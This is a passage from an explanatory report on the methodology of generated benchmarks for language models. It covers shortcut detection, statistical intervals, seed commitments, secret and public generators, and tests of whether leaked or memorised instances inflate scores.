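Pairs can also create new shortcuts. In a room-booking family, the acceptable booking sits exactly at a limit that the unacceptable one crosses. The rule "if the room is exactly full, say yes" therefore gets 66.5% right at the easiest level. The team reduced other shortcuts when it revised the test. In the first version, a simple check of opening hours, seats or equipment could reject 60% of the unacceptable bookings at the two harder levels. The revision cut this to 30% and 15%.

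#### Item accuracy and group accuracy

Item accuracy is the share of individual instances that a model gets right. Group accuracy is the share of groups in which it gets every member right. The table shows averages over the 13 families.

| Model | Item accuracy | Group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SL-27B AutoThink | 94.0% | 86.9% |
| GLM-5.3, lowest reasoning effort | 91.7% | 82.2% |
| Perplexity Decider | 83.4% | 70.1% |
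| Kev 27B | 70.6% | 44.2% |
| Clef 27B | 60.0% | 24.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, no reasoning | 52.7% | 14.3% |
| Random guessing | 39.6% | 16.1% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro without reasoning beats random guessing by 13 points on single instances but falls below it on groups. This can happen when a model gives every member of a group the same answer, which random guessing often doesn't do. Of the 40 decision models in the study, 19 scored below random guessing on groups, though some of them couldn't read the longest cases.

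The study emphasises that two models, Perplexity Decider and JEV-27B, are only 2.6 points apart on the public test sets but 26 points apart in group accuracy on the generated tasks. Group scoring explains only part of that contrast, because their item accuracies on the same generated tasks already differ by 13 points (83.4% and 70.3%).

A model that fails a group may have used the decisive fact but given it too little weight. In the example above, Perplexity Decider gave the first product an 86% chance of meeting the conditions and the second an 84% chance, so it ranked them correctly but answered yes to both. Across 2,400 yes-or-no pairs, it ranked 92.3% correctly but got both answers right in only 74.1%. Clef 27B ranked 78.6% correctly and got both answers right in 25.0%.

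The team also drew 4,200 new instances from seven of the generators, and the group accuracy of 34 models changed by at most 2 points. These stable scores don't show whether the models used shortcuts, because new seeds reproduce whatever patterns the generator has. The same company made the test and the best-scoring model, SL-27B AutoThink, so an independent set of cases would be especially useful.

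### How to look for shortcuts

An evaluator can combine these methods into one procedure, which should start before any large model takes the test.

You can look for patterns that reveal the answer by training simple predictors on partial inputs. The first inputs to try are the options, the question, the text length, and counts of facts and rules. You can then withhold each part that the task is supposed to need, such as the user's request or the description of the causes, and write the best rule you can for predicting the answer from the rest. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) uses random forests in this way on questions about images, without the images. It trains on some of the questions and tests on the others, and no feature may depend on the answer to the question being tested. If the test has contrast pairs, which are near-identical questions with different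 answers, both members of a pair should be in the same part of the data. Otherwise the predictor learns one member's answer, applies it to the other and scores below chance.

**2. Compare the results with chance.** The baseline should be the highest score from random guessing, always giving the most common answer or always choosing the most common position. With 600 yes-or-no questions, luck can move a score by 4 points in either direction, so the 52.7% in DecisionPivot is compatible with chance. *PetriBench* (2026), a test about networks in which tokens move from place to place, gave its predictor counts of places, links and tokens. On three of its tasks, accuracy changed by less than 5 points. If a predictor does much better than the baseline, its score should be reported next to the models' scores, as Clarke and colleagues recommend.

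**3. Rebalance the instances.** Shuffle the options and the order of the facts, make each answer equally common at each difficulty level, and discard instances until the strongest simple features no longer predict the answer. Then train the predictors again, because features that fail individually may still predict it in combination. The formula for k shows when this becomes impractical.

**4. Contrast pairs** are made by changing one decisive fact, keeping the rest, and having the solver compute the new answer. In the race puzzle, replacing "Dee finished first" with "Ana finished first" changes the order from Dee, Ana, Cal, Ben to Ana, Cal, Dee, Ben. The answer to "Who was second?" changes from Ana to Cal, but the answer to "Who was last?" is still Ben. Pairs whose answer changes and pairs whose answer stays the same are both useful, because a model shouldn't be able to assume that every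 change matters.

The changed fact also needs to vary in kind and place. Wang and colleagues' generator breaks the proof of each wrong candidate conclusion at a random place. If it always broke the last step, a model would only need to check that step. But random breaks sometimes remove the rule that leads directly to a candidate. If no irrelevant rule mentions that candidate, the model can eliminate it without checking any proof.

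Vompa and Tammet made pairs of SimpleLogic problems by removing a rule that the proof needed and adding a useless rule with the same conclusion, or the reverse. In the labels-first data, this reduced the correlation between the number of rules and the answer from 0.42 to almost zero. But the correlation was −0.41 among the edited problems alone, so the correlations in the edited and unedited problems had only cancelled each other out. They note that a model that could recognise edited problems could still use the correlation to predict the answer. An evaluator should therefore edit both members of a pair, or run the predictors separately on the edited and unedited problems.

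**5. Testing on a second generator for the same task.** The second generator should draw its instances in a different way, as the two SimpleLogic methods do, and ideally a different person should write it. Changing only the names and sentences would leave most of the patterns in place. If a model's score falls, the second set may just be harder, so the evaluator should match the two sets on depth, size and solver effort. It also helps to run a model known to follow the full method, or to check whether the simple predictors' scores fall by a similar amount.

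Once the real models have taken the test, the evaluator can check whether they rely on a known shortcut by scoring the instances where the shortcut gives the right answer separately from those where it doesn't. In the tool-call family, that means reporting a separate score for the 50 calls that fit the schema but not the request. A model that gets 95% of the other calls right and only 10% of these is probably ignoring the request, even though its overall score would be about 88%.

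## Deciding how many instances to draw and what to publish

Each extra instance takes time and money to run, so the evaluator has to decide how many to draw. Drawing more makes the score depend less on which instances happened to be drawn, but it doesn't measure how the model does on task families the test leaves out.

### Sampling error within one family

Suppose a model solves 80% of 400 race puzzles that a generator drew independently. Another 400 puzzles would give a slightly different score, and the standard error measures the typical size of such chance differences. For answers that are either right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula

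SE = √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the accuracy and n the number of instances. Here it comes to √(0.8 × 0.2/400) = 0.02, or 2 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it is about ±3.9 points. Halving it takes four times as many instances.

The formula breaks down near 0% and 100%. Trashchenkov (2026), in *Power Systems Agent Benchmark*, reports that one AI agent passed all 41 of the newly generated engineering cases. The formula gives that score an interval of ±0, although 41 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 7%. The Wilson interval, a common alternative, copes better with small samples. For 83 right answers out of 100 it runs from 74% to 89%, the range that Canada's innovation department gives for this example in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*

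### When the instances come from several families

Now suppose the 400 instances come from 20 families, with 20 from each, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.3. This means 30% of the variation in right and wrong answers comes from differences between families. If the model's average accuracy is 80%, its accuracy would vary across families with a standard deviation of about 22 points.

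If the score is supposed to describe a wider domain, such as logic puzzles in general, the 20 families are themselves a sample, and a small one. The design effect shows how much this increases the variance (the square of the standard error). With m instances per family and a correlation of ρ, it is

1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7.

The standard error grows by √6.7, from 2 points to 5.2, and the interval widens to about ±10. The 400 instances are worth about 60 independent ones. Other ways of dividing up the instances give very different results:

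| Families | Instances per family | Total | 95% interval for the wider domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 400 | ±10.1 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 20,000 | ±9.6 |
| 100 | 4 | 400 | ±5.4 |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | ±3.9 |

Running 50 times as many instances from the same 20 families hardly helps, while spreading the original 400 over 100 families nearly halves the interval. (With only 20 families, a stricter calculation replaces 1.96 with 2.09, which gives ±10.8.)

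Which interval is right depends on the claim:

- For one family, ±3.9 applies.
- For the average over exactly these 20 families, the differences between families are no longer a source of error, because the test includes all of them. Only 70% of the variance remains, and the interval shrinks to ±3.3.
- For a wider domain that the 20 families stand for, it is ±10.

NIST, the US standards agency, makes a similar distinction in *New Report*, its summary of *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). "Benchmark accuracy" is performance on the fixed set of questions, and "generalized accuracy" is performance on the larger population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

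Even ±10 is too narrow, because it is calculated as if the families were a random sample of the domain. Developers choose families they know how to generate and check, and no formula can correct for the kinds of problem they couldn't include. DecisionPivot's stable results on fresh instances, for example, show only that sampling error within its existing families was small.

Clusters also occur inside a family, when several questions concern the same race or several instances differ in one fact. Miller found that allowing for shared passages tripled the standard error in DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages. In MGSM, which translates each of 250 problems into several languages, allowing for shared problems made it 1.9 times as large. The usual remedy is to treat each cluster as a single unit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026),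 for instance, resamples each question together with all its paraphrases.

Some errors don't shrink as the sample grows. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows in simulations that ordinary confidence intervals miss the true value more often as the number of items rises, because they don't include the effect of choosing one prompt or one judge model. For a generated test, this is a reason to use several templates and report how much the score varies between them.

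### Giving two models the same instances

If two models get different instances, one may get an easier set. Giving both the same instances prevents this. Models also tend to fail on the same hard problems, so much of the remaining noise cancels when their scores are compared.

Suppose model A solves 320 of 400 instances and model B solves 304, a lead of 4 points. If each model had its own instances, the interval for the difference would be ±5.7 points, so the lead could easily be chance. Now suppose both had the same 400, of which both solved 290, A alone solved 30 and B alone solved 14. The standard error of the difference is

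√((s − d²)/n),

where s is the share of instances that exactly one model solved (44 of 400, or 11%) and d is the difference (0.04). This gives 1.6 points and an interval of ±3.2, so A is probably ahead.

The analysis has to keep the pairs together. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) describe how an evaluator who resamples two matched sets of results separately gets intervals that are too wide, an error that readers can't see in the published numbers.

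A similar formula shows how many instances a comparison needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d at the usual 5% significance level, the number is roughly

n = 7.85 × s/d².

For a difference of 3 points and s = 11%, that is about 960 instances. Miller gets a similar result, 969, and so suggests at least 1,000 questions for a new test. But that result assumes no randomness in the answers. With one pass-or-fail answer per question and Miller's other assumptions, s is about 44% and the same calculation gives about 3,900. A small pilot can provide an estimate of s.

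If ten models are equally good, about two of the 45 pairs will still appear to differ at the 5% level. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) therefore extends the paired test to several models at once.

### New instances or repeated answers

A model may solve a puzzle on one attempt and fail on the next. Its score therefore depends on which instances came up and on how it happened to answer them. If each of n instances gets K answers, the variance of the average score is

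(V + W/K)/n,

where V is the variation in difficulty between instances and W is the average variation between answers to the same instance. Repeated answers reduce only the second part, while new instances reduce both.

In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, so V = 1/12 and W = 1/6. Asking every question a second time cuts the variance by a third, while asking the same number of new questions instead would cut it by half. Repeating the original questions any number of times could not cut it by more than two thirds.

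*Beyond the Singular* (2025) concentrates on repeated answers because most benchmarks have a fixed number of questions. Repeated answers can help a lot in that case. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimates that two typical models had to differ by 11 points on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for the difference to be statistically significant. Pairing the results reduced this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers reduced it to between 2 and 4. With a generator, the evaluator can usually draw more instances instead of collecting repeated answers.

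Repeats are still useful for measuring how reliable a model is, or when each instance takes a long time to build. NIST gives an example in which a group of models averaged about 83% on each of two tasks, but the average alone would not show how the results differed. On questions about small tables, the models were fairly consistent across repeats of the same question but did much better on some questions than on others. They were less consistent across repeats of questions about logical fallacies, and their scores varied less from one question to another.

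An evaluator who collects ten answers to each of 400 instances should average the ten first and then calculate the standard error across instances, because the 4,000 answers are not independent results. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's output is) just to reduce noise. Doing so changes the model's behaviour, and in the example above it would leave the total variance the same while making repeats useless.

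### What an average can hide

Suppose model A solves 95% of the instances in ten families and 65% in ten others, and model B does the reverse. Both average 80%, so a paired comparison of the averages shows no difference, even though the models differ by 30 points in every family.

Real results can also cancel out in this way. In one *Reasoning Core* experiment, adding Reasoning Gym problems to a small model's training data raised its score on the reading test DROP by 6.1 points and lowered its score on a set of algorithmic tasks by 2.9. Its scores on two other tests barely changed, so the average gain over all four was 0.9 points. Weighting can hide failures too. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025) describes an agent whose poor results on content management tasks hardly affected its overall score, because those tasks had a weight of about 6%.

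The evaluator should therefore publish results for each family, but per-family results need larger samples. With 20 instances and 80% accuracy, the interval for a single family is about ±17.5 points, so a table of 20 such results would be mostly noise. The evaluator needs many families to support a claim about a broad domain, and a few hundred instances from each relevant family to support a claim about a model's weak spots.

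### What to publish

Another evaluator should be able to regenerate the instances, grade the answers again and recalculate the intervals. This requires:

- the exact version of the generator, all its settings, and the versions of the libraries and solvers it uses
- the seeds, or a commitment to secret ones
- the prompts and the checker, including the checker's settings
- the model version, the company that served it, the token limit, the reasoning effort and any tools
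- the number of excluded instances at each difficulty level, with their seeds and the reasons
- the result for each instance (right, wrong or unfinished), so that others can make paired comparisons

*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, asks for many of the same details. It notes that companies serving the same model may provide versions with materially different capabilities, and that answers can vary even at a temperature of zero. Even with complete records, a rerun will usually match the original score only approximately.

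Publishing the seeds also makes it harder to choose a flattering sample. If an evaluator generated 20 sets of 400 instances and reported the set on which a favoured model did best, chance alone would raise an 80% score by about 3.7 points. Announcing a simple rule in advance, such as using seeds 1 to 400, prevents this.

If the seeds have to stay secret during the test, the evaluator can commit to them with a hash, a short code that a program computes from any text or file. Changing one character gives a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the hash to an unpredictable text. The steps are:

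1. Choose a secret seed and a long random string.
2. Publish the hash of the two together before testing any model.
3. Publish the seed and the string after the test, so that anyone can recompute the hash.

Without the random string, an outsider could hash every seed up to a million and find the match. The commitment shows that the evaluator fixed the seed before the test, but they could still have tried several seeds and picked one they liked. The evaluator can prevent this by combining the secret seed with a public random number drawn later, such as a lottery result. Once the seed is public, the next round needs a new one.

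### Why the same seed can give a different puzzle

A seed fixes a generator's choices only if the underlying software stays the same. In Python, the function `random()` gives the same sequence for the same seed in every version, but Hettinger (2015) explains in *random.randrange() biased output* that the sequences from functions built on it may change between minor releases. One of these functions, `randrange()`, picks a whole number from a range. According to a message on Python's bug tracker, its developers changed it because the old method did not spread its choices evenly enough. The documentation of Python's *random* module also records a change in how it handles text seeds.

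Suppose the race generator uses `randrange()` to pick the finishing order and the clues. After such an update, seed 7 could produce a different race with a different answer, with no error message. A new solver version can have the same effect, for example if it solves a puzzle on which the old version timed out. Bentham and Srikumar, whose simulator includes a language model, found that reproducing their files exactly also depends on the hardware, so they document the graphics processor and the library versions.

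To detect such changes, the evaluator can store a hash of every instance and compare it after regenerating the test. Hashing the formal problem, the rendered text and the reference answer separately makes it easier to find the cause. If only the hash of the text has changed, the template is the likely cause. *Reasoning Core* records the exact samples used in each experiment along with hashes of its generators' behaviour. It's also wise to keep the instances, because they can't be recovered from their hashes.

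If the generator is public and the test is still secret, the hashes should stay secret too. Otherwise, anyone could generate instances from many seeds and look for a match.

### Open and secret generators

Publishing a generator lets other people find its mistakes. The audit in *Reasoning Core*, for example, found mistakes in 13 Reasoning Gym tasks. The owner's checks may miss such mistakes. In Trashchenkov's test, the checker located electrical faults wrongly, and the reference solver gave the same wrong locations because both used the same incorrect function. The error was noticed only when the checker rejected an answer that three agents had all given.

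But a public generator also gives developers unlimited practice material. *EnigmaForge* argues that "nothing needs to stay secret because nothing is fixed", which is right about individual instances but not about the kind of problem. There are several possible arrangements:

| What is public | What outsiders can check | What developers can train on |
|---|---|---|
| Generator and seeds | Everything | The exact test |
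| Generator, with seeds secret until after the test | The code, and later the instances | Any number of similar instances |
| Only some examples | The examples | The examples and imitations of them |
| Nothing | Nothing, so they have to trust the evaluator | Only what they learn from running the test |

Trashchenkov uses the second arrangement and publishes only overall results for the secret cases, because an agent's solution would reveal the answer. Outsiders therefore can't make paired comparisons. Publishing only "right" or "wrong" for each instance, under a meaningless number, would make those comparisons possible and reveal very little.

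*TeamBench* (2026), a test of cooperating AI agents, also has public generators and hidden seeds. For 72% of the hidden instances, every file differed from the public version, but the average similarity was 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its documentation states that new seeds don't fully prevent contamination. Its leaderboard also draws new seeds for each submission, so two models may get different instances, and the comparison then loses the benefit of pairing. Running a few older models again on each new set would restore that benefit.

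Keeping the generator secret offers more protection, but less once examples are public, because developers could write generators that imitate them. *ARC-GEN* (2025) provides such generators for all 400 public training tasks of ARC, a set of visual puzzles. ISED recommends withholding a large proportion of a test set, because companies can use the released part to produce more training data. In July 2026, NIST started an evaluation programme whose test data stay hidden from developers, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

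For most generated tests, it is probably best to publish most of the generators, keep a few whole families secret and let independent reviewers inspect those under a confidentiality agreement. Picking the secret families at random before release helps them resemble the public ones. *Excess Separability* (2026) gives similar advice for individual questions and points out that reserving a matched set takes little effort at the start and much more later. When a secret family has served its purpose, the evaluator can publish its code and replace it with a new family.

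## Testing whether leaked instances raise scores

An evaluator who publishes some instances and keeps others secret can measure the effect of a leak directly. A model that has memorised the public instances should score higher on them than on secret ones from the same generator.

### Comparing public and secret instances

For the race puzzle, the test could work like this:

1. Generate 800 different puzzles with the same settings and split them at random into two sets of 400.
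2. Test a few existing models on both sets.
3. Publish one set with its answers and keep the other secret.
4. Test later models on both sets.

Because the settings are the same, the two sets should be about equally hard and have about the same share of invalid instances. One set may still be slightly easier by chance, and the existing models' scores show by how much. If those models score 2 points higher on the public set and a later model scores 6 points higher, the best estimate of the leak's effect is 4 points.

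That estimate would be very uncertain with 400 puzzles per set. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap of d at the 5% significance level, each set needs about

n = 7.85 × 2p(1 − p)/d²

instances, where p is the model's accuracy. At 50% accuracy, a gap of 5 points takes about 1,570 instances per set, and 400 are enough only for a gap of about 10 points.

Real leaks can easily produce smaller gaps. A model that solves half of the puzzles gains 5 points from memorising a tenth of the public set, because it would have solved half of those puzzles anyway. A model that already solves 90% gains 1 point, and detecting that gain takes about 14,000 instances per set. The test therefore works best on tasks that models often fail.

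### The PARAMETR-Bench experiment

*PARAMETR-Bench*, a small project that a particle physicist started in 2026, is trying this test on real models. Its four tasks ask an AI agent to analyse simulated physics data, for example to estimate how fast the universe is expanding. The developer published the instances from seeds 10 to 13 at the hardest level, including the data files, the prompts and the grading rubrics with the correct answers. Publishing all of this makes the files more likely to end up in the training data of later models. The developer keeps four other seeds secret.

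In May 2026, the developer tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on both sets. The developer plans to return to the experiment after about a year, when newer models may have trained on the files. The results so far are a baseline and don't show whether a leak of this kind raises scores or whether the test could detect it.

The sets are probably too small to detect anything but a large effect. Four tasks with four seeds each make 16 instances per set, and each instance gets a graded score instead of a simple right or wrong. The smallest gap that the test would detect 80% of the time is about

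2.8 × √(2/16) × s ≈ s,

where s is the standard deviation of the scores across instances. If s is 25 points, the gap has to be about 25 points too. The rubrics contain about 1,900 pass-or-fail criteria per set, which sounds like plenty, but nearly 120 of them belong to each instance, and one early mistake in an analysis can fail many at once. A pilot with a single seed also suggests a lot of noise. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 74% when it had 10 turns to work and 65% when it had 15.

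If the scores showed no gap, the test's developer would count that as evidence that the test resists leaks even after direct exposure. The evidence would be weak, because each set has only 16 instances and model developers might never train on the files or might filter them out. Training an open model on the public set would show whether the comparison can detect a known leak.

The difficulty levels didn't work as intended either. The two strongest models scored lowest on the hard level, as expected, but did better on medium than on easy. Each level had only eight instances, so the reversal may be chance. The scoring may also explain it, because harder levels have more data and each mistake loses a smaller share of the marks. The reversal doesn't affect the leak test, which uses the hard level for both sets.

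### When a fresh instance isn't new

The comparison fails if the secret instances have leaked too. This can happen even if nobody reveals them, because a generator that can produce only a few different problems may repeat ones that have already leaked.

In a 4-by-4 Sudoku, each row, column and 2-by-2 block contains the digits 1 to 4. There are 24 ways to fill the top-left block and 12 ways to complete the grid from there, so only 288 completed grids exist. A generator can blank out 8 of the 16 cells in 12,870 ways, which gives up to 3.7 million puzzles, though many have more than one solution. A model that has memorised the 288 grids (4,608 digits) can solve any of these puzzles by finding a grid that matches the digits shown. A 9-by-9 Sudoku has about 6.7 × 10^21 completed grids.

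Suppose a generator can produce N different problems, all equally likely. If L of them have leaked, a fresh sample of n contains nL/N leaked problems on average. If the leaked set itself came from k random draws, it probably contains repeats, and the expected share of leaked problems in a fresh sample is

1 − (1 − 1/N)^k.

| Random draws leaked | Leaked share of fresh 4-by-4 Sudoku solutions (N = 288) | Leaked share of fresh race puzzles (N = 2,856) |
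|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 30% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 97% |

The second column counts solutions, and the third counts the race puzzles with four clues and exactly one solution. With 1,000 leaked Sudokus, even a 20-point benefit from memorised solutions would produce a gap of only 0.6 points between the public and secret sets.

The solutions of 4-by-4 Sudokus can leak despite the huge number of possible instances that Srivastava and colleagues cite for BeyondBench. They also rely on transformations that turn a problem into an equivalent one with different text. This defeats a search for exact copies, but the problem stays the same in substance.

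An evaluator should count distinct problems and distinct solutions, ignoring differences that don't matter, such as names, and exclude from the secret set anything that is also in the public one. Another option is to remove the overlap from the training data. *Integrating Arithmetic Learning Improves Mathematical Reasoning in Smaller Models* (2025) reports that training on generated arithmetic made two small models better at GSM8K. To check whether shared calculations explained this, the researchers deleted the generated examples containing calculations from the GSM8K test, except those with single-digit numbers, which they expect any model to memorise. When they trained the models again, the results were largely the same.

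### Rewritten versions of known problems

A test written by people usually has no secret set from the same source, so researchers often rewrite the known problems and compare scores on the originals and the variants. But the variants may differ from the originals in ways other than being new.

#### GSM-Symbolic and its critics

The best-known study of this kind is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024). The researchers turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and made 50 variants of each by changing names and numbers. The 25 models they tested generally did worse on the variants, which they took as a sign that language models don't genuinely reason. *Towards more rigorous evaluations* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, 2024) criticised the study's statistics.

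Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with 20 of the models, all open and with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Their analysis accounts for the relationship between an original problem and its 50 variants. The drop was statistically significant for only 8 of the 20 models.

They also found that the variants contain larger numbers than the originals, although the original study had said the range didn't increase significantly. To measure this, they added the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in each problem. A problem with 5 and 2 gets 1, and one with 50 and 20 gets 3. When they controlled for this measure, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

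In another check, the models wrote a Python function for each problem and a computer ran it. The size of the numbers then no longer had a significant effect. For phi-2, the drop remained when the model worked in ordinary language but disappeared when it wrote code, which suggests that it had trouble with the arithmetic. For gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, the researchers found no explanation except patterns learned from training data.

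This reanalysis weakens the claim about language models in general, but it doesn't show that the other 12 models had no drop. With only 100 original problems, a real drop of a few points could easily fail to reach significance, and adding more variants wouldn't fix that. If no model had a real drop, about one of the 20 would be expected to cross the threshold by chance, so eight is more than chance would usually produce, although the results aren't independent because every model answered the same problems. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so neither study shows how current models would do.

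#### Larger drops on older problems

Cheng and colleagues tested 16 newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on the variants that their VeRA system makes from existing problems. The table shows average accuracy.

| Test | Original problems | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on variants | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 94.9% | 95.2% | +0.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 84.5% | 70.2% | −14.2 |
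| AIME 2025 | 30 | 79.2% | 72.1% | −7.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | 79.3% | 79.4% | +0.1 |
| Beyond-AIME | 100 | 58.3% | 57.3% | −1.0 |

When the same system rewrote problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME mathematics contests, 14 of the 16 models lost more points on the 2024 problems, which had been public for longer. GPT-5.1 lost 16.7 points on the 2024 problems and 0.3 on the 2025 problems. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the models were more familiar with the older problems.

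Comparing two years helps because it cancels any effect that rewriting has on every problem, but it doesn't cancel differences in how much harder particular variants became. One 2024 problem involves colouring the corners of an octagon, which has 256 possible colourings. The variant has 12 corners and 4,096 colourings, and it requires more cases. Gemini 3 Pro solved the original and failed the variant. The researchers attribute the failure to a memorised pattern, but the longer calculation is an equally plausible explanation.

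The difference between the years could also be due to chance. If the average change varies from problem to problem with a standard deviation of 25 points, the difference has a standard error of about 6.5 points, close to the observed difference of 7.1. The agreement between models is weaker evidence against chance than it seems, because they all had the same 60 problems. The 2025 problems were also public before most of these models came out, so they may have leaked too.

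#### Variants with proved answers

Wrong reference answers can also make scores drop. Zhou and colleagues' variants of MATH problems largely avoid this, because Lean has checked a proof of each answer.

Some small models still did much worse on these variants. Qwen2-1.5B lost 21.1 points on the easiest of five difficulty levels and 12.0 on the next, and Llama-3.2-3B lost up to 15.1. Other models improved, often because the rewritten problem was clearer or depended less on a diagram. The drops had almost no correlation with changes in text length or the size of the numbers, and only a weak correlation (0.17) with longer solutions. Larger numbers are therefore an unlikely explanation, but this doesn't establish memorisation, and the researchers don't claim that it does.

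### Qwen2.5 and the RandomCalculation test

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a generator to investigate why Qwen2.5 models' scores on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose even when other researchers trained the models by reinforcement learning with random or incorrect rewards. The same training did little or nothing for Llama models.

The team first tested for memorised text by giving each model the first 60% of every MATH-500 problem and letting it continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete problems. For Llama3.1-8B, the rates were 3.8% and 2.4%. On problems released in May 2025, after Qwen2.5, the Qwen model's rates were 0% and 2%. A model can't deduce a problem's exact wording, so these results are strong evidence that Qwen2.5 had seen many MATH-500 problems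 in training. They don't show how many points the model gained from them.

The team then built RandomCalculation, which generates arithmetic expressions of any length from random numbers and operations. Untrained Qwen2.5 models did worse as the number of steps grew, with no sign of memorised answers. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with correct rewards steadily improved its results. Random rewards made training unstable and did not reliably improve results, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse.

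Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination explains the earlier gains on MATH-500, but it probably explains only part of them. Long arithmetic differs from competition mathematics in other ways besides not having leaked, so fresh variants of the MATH-500 problems would have been a closer comparison. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also scored much lower with its official chat template than without it, and much of the apparent gain from training came from the model getting used to the template.

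The text-completion check would also work for generated tests. An evaluator could give a model the first two clues of a public race puzzle and see how often it produces the other two. Doing the same with the secret puzzles would show how often it does so by luck.

### Near-duplicates in meaning

A training example can show how to solve a test problem without sharing its wording. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) calls such an example a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test problem.

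Researchers searched the published training data of the language model Olmo 3. The search covered 1% of the general training text and all the data from the later stages, about 260 gigabytes in total. A program converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared it with the embedding of each test problem. A language model then judged a sample of the closest matches, and a stronger model checked the ones it flagged.

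All the problems in MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. Standard filters look mainly for shared text, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates. "Contamination" may be too strong a word for MBPP. One of its tasks is to flatten a nested list, which is ordinary programming knowledge that is useful for a model to learn from the web.

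The search also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic's test puzzles in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. The Olmo team has since fixed this. A program generated the puzzles, but evaluators reuse the same published set, so it can leak like any other fixed test.

#### What training on duplicates did

The researchers then trained Olmo 3 on copies or semantic duplicates of half a test and measured its accuracy on both halves. This closely resembles comparing public and secret instances, except that the leak is certain. MuSR consists of stories that require several steps of reasoning.

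| Test and training data | Before training | Half used for training | Other half | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 0.6 |
| MuSR, regenerated stories | 66.0% | 85.8% | 86.2% | −0.4 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 5.0 |
| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 14.2 |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | 1.5 |

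Training on exact copies of MuSR instances raised the score by more than 20 points, but comparing the exposed and unexposed halves would have shown almost no gap. The same comparison would have detected training on copies of MBPP. An evaluator who finds no gap therefore can't conclude that exposure had no effect, because training on some instances can raise scores on the others just as much.

The researchers call the gain "shallow generalization" when it doesn't reach related tests. Their evidence that it doesn't reach them is weaker. Accuracy on a second set of mystery stories stayed at about 28%, but guessing would get about 24%, so the set may have been too hard to show any improvement. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP problems raised the score on HumanEval, another programming test, from 55.3% to 67.0%. The training examples also included reasoning written by Claude Opus 4.5, so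 Olmo 3 may have learned a better way of working through the stories.

Another experiment added fewer duplicates. The researchers estimated from MBPP that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test problem, and they added MuSR duplicates at that rate for each of 125 problems. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the half of MuSR without added duplicates than versions trained without any duplicates. This rate may be unrealistic for MuSR, since the search found no natural duplicates of it. With all 125 problems duplicated, MuSR stories also made up 5% of the training examples. Olmo 3 showed no effect after five passes, and its later gap was partly due to a lower score for the version trained without duplicates.

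### Finding the cause of a drop

If a model does worse on new versions of a known test, there are at least four possible explanations, and each needs a different check:

| Explanation | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The model memorised the originals | Give it the first part of each original and see whether it can complete the text |
| The variants are harder | Draw new numbers of the same size, match the number of steps, and let the model run code |
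| Some variants are invalid | Solve them with an independent program and have a person review the disagreements |
| The drop is chance | Compare each original with its own variants and calculate the interval across the originals |

A test for memorised answers has to change the numbers in a problem enough to change the answer, without making the calculation harder. Changing only the names isn't a good test, because the old answer is still right.

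Models that finished training before the originals appeared can help separate the first two explanations. They can't have memorised the originals, so a drop in their scores must come from harder or invalid variants, or from chance. For AIME 2025, if a model from 2024 loses as many points as a newer model on the same variants, memorisation probably isn't the main reason for the newer model's drop.

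## Testing models that were trained on the same generator

If a developer trains a model on a public generator's output, the model can score higher on the test without having seen any of the test instances. Because it has practised that kind of problem, it should do equally well on public, secret and newly drawn instances, so comparing its scores on them would not reveal the training.

### Why new seeds don't help

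For a larger race puzzle with eight runners and eight true clues, the generator can choose the finishing order and clues in about 1.2 trillion ways, so a training set of 100,000 of these puzzles will almost never include one that later appears in a test.

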